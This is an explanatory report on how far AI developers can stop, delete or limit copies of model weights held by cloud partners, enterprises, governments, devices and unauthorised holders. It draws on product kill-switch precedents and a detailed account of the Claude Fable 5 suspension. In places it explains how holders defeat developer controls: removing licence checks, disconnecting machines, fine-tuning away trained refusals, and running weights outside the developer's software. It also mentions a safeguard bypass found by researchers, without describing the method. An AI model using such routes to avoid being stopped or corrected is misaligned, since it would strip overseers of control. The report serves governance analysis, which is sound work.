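# Developer control over model copies held by cloud partners, enterprises and governments

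## Where copies of a model sit and what it takes to stop one

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a file of numbers. The organisation that trained it, the developer, usually keeps the file on its own servers and sells answers over the internet. But developers also hand the file to others. Cloud companies run models under contract, some firms run them on machines in their own buildings, governments run them on closed networks, and phone makers ship small ones inside the phone. Occasionally a file ends up with people who were never meant to have it. A model can therefore be running in any of six places when its developer decides it must stop, perhaps because it has turned out to be dangerous or because a customer has broken the terms. In which of the six is that decision enough to stop it?

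### Weights, copies and derivatives

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can reuse or adapt the model without repeating the training.

To run a model, a computer cuts the user's text into numbered pieces, runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and gets a probability for every piece of text that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what this takes: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text), an account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any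 input. Someone who has these items and suitable chips needs nothing more from the developer to run the model, and could run it even if the developer had gone out of business.

Chips are less of an obstacle to running a copy of a model than the cost of training suggests. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) to train, but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. A file that size fits on one ordinary disk and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

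A copy is any stored or running instance of the weights, including backups and compressed versions that store each number with fewer digits to save memory. A derivative is a model made by changing a copy, most often by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that anyone with downloaded weights can fine-tune them, combine them with other models, remove safety mechanisms and pass the result on, all without the developer knowing.

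Distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a borderline case. The student may behave much like the teacher, but its weights are not a modified copy of the teacher's, so a developer could stop every copy and derivative of its model and still leave the student running.

### The six places

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a scale from hosted services, where the model's owner keeps the most control, to released weights. The table below adds detail to this scale. The holder of a copy is the person or organisation that controls the machine it is on, and "connected" means that a signal from outside could reach that machine.

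| Place | Who holds the weights | Who controls the machine | Is it connected? | Who can see its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, often on rented hardware | Yes | Developer |
| Cloud partner | Partner, from a copy the developer delivered | Partner | Yes | Customer and, depending on the settings, the partner |
| On-premises installation (servers the customer owns or controls) | Customer | Customer | If the customer allows it | Customer |
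| Air-gapped government network (no link to outside networks) | Government or its contractor | Government or its contractor | No | Government, sometimes its contractor |
| Consumer device | User | User, though the device maker supplies the operating system | On and off | User, and the app's maker if the app reports back |
| Unauthorised holder | Whoever took or received the file | Whoever took or received the file | As the holder chooses | The holder |

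A developer does not always operate its model when customers buy access through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the software a developer delivers and puts it in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, their logs, or what customers type and receive.

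The parties who can see how a model is used may also change, even if the model file stays in place. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allowed Amazon to share customers' data with the model's developer. By November 2026, the same document listed that setting as legacy and stated that Amazon does not currently share such content. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to three of its recent Claude models, so Amazon itself now keeps prompts and answers for those models for up to 30 days and may review them.

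When a model runs on a customer's own servers, the developer has to rely on controls it built into the software beforehand. *Structured access* (2022), an early proposal for letting people use a model without giving up all control of it, suggests licence keys for copies on the user's hardware. The developer can in theory revoke access by not renewing a time-limited licence, but it has no direct way to monitor what the customer does before the licence expires. The same applies to copies on phones and laptops, though there may be millions of them.

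Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model after moving to a classified network earlier that year. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had named Microsoft as its partner in the deployment. A classified network is not necessarily strictly air-gapped, and a cloud company may run one on the government's behalf, so some copies belong in two rows of the table. Stopping a copy depends less on which row it belongs in than on who administers the machine and whether the developer's signal can reach it.

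Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. These models have no row of their own because their copies fall under several rows, on both company servers and private laptops, and the people who run them do so lawfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, states that nobody can recall the weights after such a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a listing, which deters casual users, but copies stored or posted elsewhere remain. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that customer checks and monitoring then fall to the distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the model.

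Evidence is scarcest for unauthorised holders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however, in at least one case discussed below.

### Stopping, deleting and limiting

Stopping a copy of a model ends the running process but leaves the weights on disk, where whoever controls the machine can load them again. Deleting the weights from disk may not stop the model immediately, because a server that has already loaded them into memory can keep answering requests. A lasting stop therefore requires shutting down every running instance and deleting every stored copy of the weights, including backups.

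Deletion is also very hard to prove. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". He is writing about governments that want to assure one another that a dangerous model is gone. A supplier would normally hold a customer to a less strict standard, but much of his argument still applies. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs of these copies, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, for instance by measuring physical signals that a chip gives off. Barnett adds that a developer could do this to its own secure hardware far more easily than an outsider could. When the copy is on a customer's hardware, the customer has that advantage.

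Developers can also limit a model through training. A model trained to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon will refuse them on a phone in flight mode much as it does on the developer's servers, because the refusals come from the same weights as its other outputs. Every copy has this limit and needs no connection to apply it, so training is one of the few kinds of influence a developer still has inside an air-gapped network. It is a weak substitute for the ability to stop a model, because it only narrows what a running copy will do, and the developer cannot tighten the limit remotely after delivery. Filters that screen questions and answers are usually separate programs, and they protect only the copies whose holders choose to run them.

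Trained-in limits also depend on the holder leaving them alone. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. How well any such limit would withstand a determined holder remains uncertain, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A hospital that runs a model on its own servers has little reason to try removing the limits, but a thief might well start by doing so.

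### What "control" can mean

Control over a model can mean at least four things: a legal right to order a stop, a technical means to cause it, knowledge that the copy exists, and a way to verify that it has stopped. A developer can have any one of these and lack another. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability for models "controlled by a developer", a phrase that could cover quite different situations.

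A developer can have a contractual right to restrict a model's use without the technical means to enforce it. In Anthropic's litigation against the US Department of War, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce technologically, and records that Anthropic cannot shut down the deployed model. More commonly, a developer has technical control that exceeds its contractual rights. If it serves a customer from its own machines, it can cut that customer off in seconds, even if it has promised a month's notice in the contract.

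Legal rights over a copy are also of little use if the developer does not know the copy exists. Developers can require users to sign terms that forbid them to pass the weights on, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that such terms often do little to prevent it. If a customer makes an extra backup in breach of its licence, the developer may be entitled to demand its deletion but not know that the backup exists.

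Researchers are working on ways to find, or at least recognise, such copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and watermarks in the weights that are meant to survive modification. Making these watermarks robust is still an open problem. Both methods also require investigators to examine or at least query the suspect model, which they can't do when it is a file on a private disk.

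A developer can stop a copy of its software without knowing that the copy exists. Some software runs on a lease, a time-limited permission, and stops if nobody renews it. An expired lease will stop a forgotten test installation along with the main one. But the developer cannot verify through the lease alone that a copy has stopped. After it withholds the renewal, it receives nothing more from the machine, which would also happen if the holder had removed the licence check and disconnected the machine from the network.

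Knowing that a copy of a model exists does not help a developer verify that it has stopped running. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) uses the leak to show how hard it is to control access once weights are out. Although the leak was public knowledge, Meta could not use that knowledge to check whether any particular person who had downloaded the file was still running it.

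Verifying that a model has stopped does not require the authority to shut it down. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort in a future arms-control regime for AI, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspectors could then establish that the models there had stopped, even if they had no authority to order the shutdown.

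When the holder of a copy refuses to cooperate, the outcome depends on whether the developer has reach over that copy, meaning the technical means to stop it without the holder's help. On its own service the developer is the holder, so the question hardly arises, and one organisation normally has the right, means, knowledge and verification. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with deployed models, says a developer can ban particular users, limit how often they call the model, switch off a capability, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down entirely. The obstacle is mostly commercial. The framework warns that users come to depend on a model once it is in service, and that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators may then press the developer to keep it running.

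## Remote switch-offs by makers of other products

Companies that make other products have already disabled things their customers were using. Amazon erased books from e-readers, and Microsoft disabled cloud services. Someone also locked stolen combine harvesters. Other switches are only alleged, such as the one in the F-35 fighter jet, but the argument over whether it exists has shown how much a jet's owner still needs from its supplier.

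### Products with a line back to their maker

In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009), a company without the rights to the books had added them to Amazon's store, and Amazon removed them from the devices without notifying the buyers. Amazon could do this because the connection that delivers books to a Kindle can also carry an instruction to erase them. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old who lost his homework along with his copy of *1984*, sued.

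Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles", as quoted in Writers Write's *Jeff Bezos Apologizes for Kindle Controversy* (2009). That September, Amazon offered customers either the books with their old annotations or $30, according to *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book* (Helft, 2009). Amazon had presumably kept the annotations on its own servers. Amazon later paid $150,000 to settle the lawsuit and promised to "mostly" leave customers' books alone, as Digital Trends' *Amazon to Fork Out $150,000 For Unbooking Kindles* put it. The company seems to have kept the technical ability to delete books but given up most of its freedom to use it.

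The best-known switch-off aimed at thieves took place in Ukraine in 2022. Russian troops in occupied Melitopol took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. They moved some of them 700 miles to Chechnya, but the machines would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. The story comes from one Ukrainian businessman, who spoke to CNN in a report that CTV News carried. Later accounts disagree about who locked the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer and LADbible (2022) credits John Deere, while The Drive noted that the reports did not identify anyone. The question of who controls the lock is relevant to AI because a cloud partner may be able to switch off a model copy that the developer cannot.

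Agrotek was unusually well placed to use a remote lock. It could track the machines by GPS, and because they were stolen stock, locking them hurt no customer. CNN's source said the soldiers were trying to crack the locks, and it is not clear whether they succeeded. Even a lock that held would only have kept the thieves from using the machines, without returning them to Agrotek.

It is disputed whether the Chinese manufacturer Yutong can switch off its electric buses remotely. In the summer of 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a Yutong bus and one from the Dutch company VDL in a disused mine, where no mobile network could interfere, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025). The VDL bus had no independent way to receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus did, and Ruter found that the manufacturer could reach its battery and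 power-supply controls through a Romanian SIM card. According to Ruter's findings in EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo*, the bus could "in theory" be stopped this way, though nobody has reported Yutong stopping one.

Yutong denied that anyone could control its buses from China. It added that software could not manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The second statement does not answer Ruter's point about the power supply. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday has better evidence for Yutong's side. In it, Movia, a Danish operator, cited later Norwegian findings that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. It is unclear whether "control" in those findings includes cutting the power, so the question of a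 remote switch-off looks open.

Ruter then announced stricter security requirements. It also considered removing the buses' SIM cards but left them in because removing them could have affected other systems that the buses need, according to Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off*. Ruter could have cut the connection at any time, but kept it because it considered the connection worth the risk.

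### A lock that needs no signal

A maker can also program a product before delivery to stop working under certain conditions. Hackers accuse the Polish train manufacturer Newag of doing this, and Newag denies it.

In spring 2022, the first of eleven Newag Impuls trains belonging to the Lower Silesian Railways came due for the overhaul required after a million kilometres. According to London Reconnections, an independent workshop called SPS won the tender and finished the overhaul, but the trains would not start and SPS could find nothing wrong with them. It hired a group of hackers called Dragon Sector to examine the control software. They reported code that locked a train after a rival company had serviced it or after it had stood still for too long. Notes from Poland reports that elsewhere in the country, some Newag trains stopped after a million kilometres and others after 21 November,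 for no apparent reason.

If Dragon Sector is right, the lock on Newag's trains needed no outside signal. Such a lock would also work on a machine with no network connection, which makes Newag the nearest precedent for a model on an air-gapped network. But the holder of the machine can examine the lock and disable it. Dragon Sector found the code and got the trains running again. In the meantime, according to Boing Boing (2023), the operator changed its timetable and ran shorter, more crowded trains, so the dispute over who could repair the trains also inconvenienced passengers.

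Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, and put the damage to its reputation at €1.37 million, according to Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains*. In its white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), Newag argues that only an authorised holder of software may decompile it (turn the running program back into something a person can read), and that the railway had never bought a licence for the control system. On this view, an operator can own a train and still have no right to find out why it will not start. A customer looking for a hidden lock in the software around an AI model might well meet the same argument.

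The affair seems to have done Newag little commercial harm. Railway Gazette's *Newag news* lists a firm order in January 2026 from the Małopolska region for seven more trains. Train operators have few manufacturers to choose from and keep their trains for decades, so distrust alone may not make them switch.

### Services the maker runs itself

When Microsoft withdrew services in 2025, it needed no hidden code or SIM card because it ran the services itself. The disputes were about who had made the decision and whether it was lawful, not whether Microsoft was able to stop the services.

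The first case concerned the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The US government sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after judges there had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Both of Microsoft's claims can be true, but they leave unclear who disconnected Khan.

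Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave British MPs a much plainer answer in February 2026, saying that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose digital service decides which members can use email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The confusion could have arisen because both the customer's administrator and the supplier can switch off a single user on a service like this, and a supplier under legal pressure may get the result it needs by talking to the administrator.

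The court responded by replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German-made alternative, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole court, and American companies will have to stop dealing with it if it has not met US concerns within 180 days. A licence issued with the sanctions exempts email, web hosting and video calls for now. One scholar cited by Cybernews thinks the exemption is meant to avoid giving European governments another reason to drop American suppliers, a movement that a later section discusses.

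The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, and staff could not open their email or the company data they used every day. In a statement carried by The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data despite "fully paid-up licences". Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global, so a longer outage could have affected many people with no part in the dispute.

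Nayara used the Indian company Rediff for interim email and went to the Delhi High Court. WorldECR (2025) reported that the court issued notice on 28 July and that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Microsoft said little beyond confirming to Hydrocarbon Processing (2025) that service was back and that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. The switch-off worked technically, but Microsoft reversed it within days of Nayara going to court in its own country. The dispute therefore ended without a hearing on whether a supplier may cut off an Indian company to comply with European sanctions.

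Microsoft made the third withdrawal on its own judgement, with no sanctions involved. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain subscriptions of a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. The ministry's other work with Microsoft, such as cybersecurity, continued.

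Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had reached its decision by reviewing its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, without opening any customer content. It found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. He thanked The Guardian because its sources had known things that Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to an AI developer enforcing its usage policy. Microsoft had complete power to stop the service, but it might not have known about the violation without the newspaper's reporting. Smith did not say where the unit took its work afterwards.

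### Maintenance in place of a switch

Some products need so much maintenance that the maker can stop them by withholding it. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and its customer TSMC uses them in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the two companies could disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2024). The sources said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely, and that the government had run simulations of an invasion. Both companies declined to comment, according to insideHPC (2024). There is no public sign that either has tried it on a working machine.

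The switch may also be unnecessary. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, each machine needs many technicians to keep it working, and they would be unlikely to stay through an invasion. An invader who captured the factory might therefore be unable to make chips in it for long.

Rumours that the US could disable its allies' F-35 jets resurfaced in March 2025, after Washington abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that "there is no kill switch" and that agreements with the buyers ensured they could sustain and operate their aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that remote disabling was possible, and Switzerland's defence ministry ruled it out.

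No public evidence contradicts them, but exported F-35s can be hobbled without a kill switch, as TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues. The Belgian chief himself said that the jets rely on worldwide logistics, with spare parts circulating between the countries that fly them. A software system called ALIS tracks each aircraft's health and positions parts and mechanics in advance, and the Pentagon is replacing it with a cloud-based successor, ODIN, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). Lockheed Martin has refused to give foreign buyers its full source code, as EurAsian Times' *NO “Kill Switch” In F-35!* notes. Each mission also needs its own data, prepared on specialised computers. The Pentagon's assurance about "agreements" is a promise to keep providing this support, which a government can break.

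Withholding support would degrade the jets gradually rather than switch them off. According to the National Security Journal, jets cut off from updates and repairs could still fly, but they would be more likely to fail in combat or be shot down. The holder would have time to look for parts elsewhere or settle its dispute with the supplier. Withholding support would also do little to stop a holder who needs the aircraft only for the next few days.

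Suspicion alone that the F-35 has a remote off switch was enough to lose sales. Two allies said publicly that they were reconsidering which fighters to buy. Portugal backed out of the F-35 over worries about American politics and possible restrictions on software, maintenance and parts, according to a later article in the National Security Journal. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, told OPB (2025) that even if the switch is a myth, the rumours probably reflect a lack of trust. Denying that the switch exists does little to reassure a buyer who is mainly worried about spare parts.

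### What an AI model has in common with these products

Remote switch-offs worked when the holder needed something only the maker could provide, or when the maker had a connection that the holder could not or would not cut. How far these conditions apply to an AI model depends on where the copy is kept.

A developer that serves a model from its own machines is in much the same position as Microsoft with its email service. It can cut off one customer without reading what that customer typed, and it may be taken to a foreign court within days. A customer who keeps a fine-tuned version of the model in the same account could lose that too, much as Nayara lost the use of its data.

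Once the weights are on the customer's machine, most of these advantages disappear. Ruter kept its SIM cards because other parts of the bus needed them. The holder of a model has no such reason to stay connected, so the developer has to supply one, for instance by bundling the model with updates or a search tool, or by leasing it. Customers who fear a cut-off are pushing suppliers for products that work without a connection. Milward told the MPs about Azure Local, a Microsoft product that can run certain workloads while disconnected for a period.

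A lock of the kind alleged against Newag would also be weaker on a model. Dragon Sector had to overcome the train's own control software, because the train will not move without it. A holder who can read a model's weights file can avoid the lock by running the weights in a program other than the developer's. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the holder from reading the file. Encryption and proposed switches in the chips, both discussed later, are meant to do this.

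Remote switch-offs are also less effective when a product can be copied. The combine harvesters that went to Chechnya could not be duplicated, so locking each one prevented its use for as long as the lock held. Of the goods in these cases, only the Orwell novels could in principle have been duplicated by a holder. Amazon's deletion reached the copies that its own software managed, but a reader who had saved the book to an ordinary computer would have kept it. A company's backups of a model may be out of the developer's reach in the same way.

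Withholding parts and technicians would have most of the effect of a remote switch-off on an F-35 or an ASML machine. A model developer has almost no equivalent leverage, because weights do not wear out. The chips that run them do fail, and the operating system needs security patches, but other companies supply the replacements and patches, and the developer could not delay them by refusing to help. If anyone has leverage over a private copy through its maintenance, it is the chip supplier.

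A model becomes outdated, because its knowledge stops at the date of its training data and newer models overtake it. A bank that has run the same model for two years may find that its competitors' systems write better code and make fewer mistakes, and it will then want the next version badly enough to consider the developer's conditions. This gives the developer leverage, but it works slowly and only on holders who care about keeping up. It is also weaker if the bank can buy a comparable model from someone else, as Nayara did with its email. It doesn't help in the case a developer would worry about most, when a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous. A model that can help someone break into a power company's network today can still do so in two years, unless the company has fixed its defences by then.

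## Stopping copies served by a cloud partner

A copy in a cloud company's data centre is much easier to stop than one on a customer's own servers, because it is always connected and the cloud company usually wants to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer may still have to ask someone else to stop it, depending on who operates the copy. Customers often have no reason to know who that is.

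### Who operates the copy

Sometimes a developer rents machines from a cloud company and runs the model on them itself. Its engineers load the weights and can shut the model down without asking anyone. In other cases the developer delivers a copy that the cloud company runs in its own accounts, so the developer needs the cloud company's cooperation to stop that copy. Both kinds of model can appear in the same catalogue and on the same monthly bill.

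Amazon Bedrock runs copies of models that developers deliver to AWS. AWS keeps a separate account for each developer's models in every Region (a cluster of data centres in one part of the world) where Bedrock operates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31 Regions, including Cape Town and Zurich. Some of these Regions may forward requests to another, so there may be fewer than 31 running copies, but Anthropic does not have the access it would need to count them.

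A developer locked out of these accounts can still set conditions for its model's use. AWS lets Anthropic decide which Claude customers are eligible for an exemption from data retention. Bedrock also blocks requests for Claude Fable 5 from any account that has not agreed to the human review Anthropic requires. Bedrock can therefore already refuse a model to one account while serving it to another, and a developer could ask AWS to refuse its model to a customer who had broken the developer's terms. The developer would have to learn of the breach from AWS or a third party.

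Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, handles Claude differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the models itself, either on Microsoft's Azure cloud or on its own infrastructure. Customers can choose between them for some models, but Fable 5 runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft also describes Anthropic as the company that operates Claude and is responsible for the level of service. Requests still go through a Microsoft web address, so Microsoft could presumably block the model too. If so, either company could stop Fable 5 in Foundry without the other's help.

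It is less clear who runs Claude on Google's cloud. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced the model on Google Cloud's Agent Platform on the day of its release but did not say who would operate it. The operator can vary even within one cloud. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 both through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which seems to be Anthropic's own service sold through an AWS account. The company able to shut off the model could therefore differ from one AWS customer to another.

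### An ordinary retirement

Developers routinely withdraw models, mostly because newer ones have replaced them. On Bedrock, a withdrawal starts when a model enters "Legacy" status. AWS tells customers when the model will stop and closes it to new customers. Existing customers may lose access if they go 15 days without using it. For models launched before 7 September 2026, the developer can also raise the price in the last few months, which gives customers a reason to leave early.

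According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, AWS removes the model from all its Regions on the final date, and requests for it fail. Microsoft says that requests for a retired model in Foundry return the web error "410 Gone". Microsoft automatically moves many customers to a newer model when it retires the old one. A customer can turn this off, but then its application stops working on the retirement date.

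The notice customers get varies a good deal. The table compares the two clouds' rules with those in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which cover the service OpenAI runs itself.

| Service | Usual notice | Published provision for a faster stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 6 months, and at least 12 months on sale | None in the lifecycle rules |
| Bedrock, models launched since then | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on safety or compliance grounds |
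| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days, or 30 for preview models; most models retire 18 months after launch | "Emergency retirement" for security or compliance problems |
| OpenAI's own service | At least 6 months, 3 for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons |

Claude models in Foundry follow Anthropic's timetable rather than Microsoft's. AWS may have the right to act quickly despite the gaps in the last column, since its contracts may give it more freedom to act than its lifecycle rules do. A later section covers contract terms.

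Some customers keep access to a model after others have lost it. A Bedrock customer that has reserved a fixed amount of computing capacity for a model can keep using it until the final date, but cannot make a new reservation once the model is in Legacy status. After the final date, the customer may still have access through a private arrangement with the developer. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to some customers after a model's shutdown.

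These exceptions show that retiring a model closes the public service but does not necessarily remove the weights. AWS must still have a copy of any retired model that it serves to someone under a private arrangement. Neither AWS nor Microsoft promises in its rules that anyone will delete the weights or their backups.

While a model is in Legacy status, a Bedrock customer can keep using a version it has already fine-tuned and can create new deployments of it, but cannot fine-tune another. This gives customers time to move to a different model. If the developer were withdrawing the model because it had turned out to be dangerous, however, most of the fine-tuned versions would probably share the problem, so a request to stop the model would have to include them.

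A model's final date can also differ between AWS Regions. AWS stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on 10 September 2026 in Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt, its US government Regions and several other places. It set the final date as 13 November in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, and 27 November in Canada. In Seoul, the model entered Legacy status only five weeks before its final date. The general rule for models of its age is at least six months, and AWS gives no reason for the difference.

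An eleven-week gap between Virginia and Canada does no harm in a routine retirement, but in an emergency it would leave the model available to customers who could send their requests to Canada. The developer therefore has to ask the cloud partner to stop serving the model in every Region at once.

To check that AWS had done what it asked, the developer could open an ordinary customer account, look up the model's status and try the model in each Region. Any request to a withdrawn model should fail. This check would be quick and useful, but it would not detect a customer with a private arrangement, a copy that AWS was running for its own tests, or a backup. For those, the developer would have to rely on AWS's word unless its contract gave it a right to inspect.

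### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and with it Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later it had to withdraw both models from all customers. The withdrawal is a good test case for an emergency stop because Fable 5 was sold through three large cloud providers as well as Anthropic's own service.

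The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

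Anthropic did not take them down by that deadline. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how much the government explained, but by both accounts Anthropic left the model running until it received a formal order.

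The order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

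AWS posted a notice about it at 9:26 p.m. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, preserves the text, which says that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all Regions. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same statement. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios.

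The stop therefore took four to five hours from the order's arrival and about nine from the government's phone call. AWS's notice does not give the time of Anthropic's request, so it is unclear how much of the evening went to legal advice and how much to switching the model off. The four hours before the order arrived were taken up by an argument about whether to stop the model at all, so a developer that had already decided to stop it could probably have moved faster.

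Other channels are less well documented. Anthropic later announced that it still had to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so the suspension evidently reached all three. If Foundry worked in June the way Anthropic's current documentation describes, Anthropic could have stopped Fable 5 there from its own machines.

Businesses that had built the model into their own products had no time to prepare. The software company GitLab offered Fable 5 in a chat tool for programmers, and anyone who selected it after the suspension got an error. Error rates stayed high until GitLab's engineers removed Fable 5 from the product, according to the company's public incident record, *Duo* (2026). In the meantime, users could manually pick another model. GitLab rated the incident as fairly minor, but the suspension might have been worse for a business whose product depended on Fable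 5 alone.

GitLab's users also show why Anthropic could not simply exclude foreigners. A person using GitLab's chat tool is a customer of Anthropic's customer, and when a cloud company runs the copy, there is one more company in between. AWS knows which company pays the bill but not necessarily the nationality of the employee using the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. Until they have them, a developer can stop a cloud model for everyone much more easily than for one group of people.

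Under the rules AWS publishes for models of Fable 5's age, customers could have expected at least a year of service and six months' notice, but they lost access after three days without notice. In its message, AWS described the measure as a revocation of access rather than a retirement, and it turned out to be temporary. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic reopened its own channels on 1 July and promised that the cloud platforms would follow "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records Fable 5 working on Bedrock that day.

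Such a quick return suggests that AWS had kept the weights and only blocked requests. This evidence is weak, because a cloud company could also delete a file of that size and copy it again within a day.

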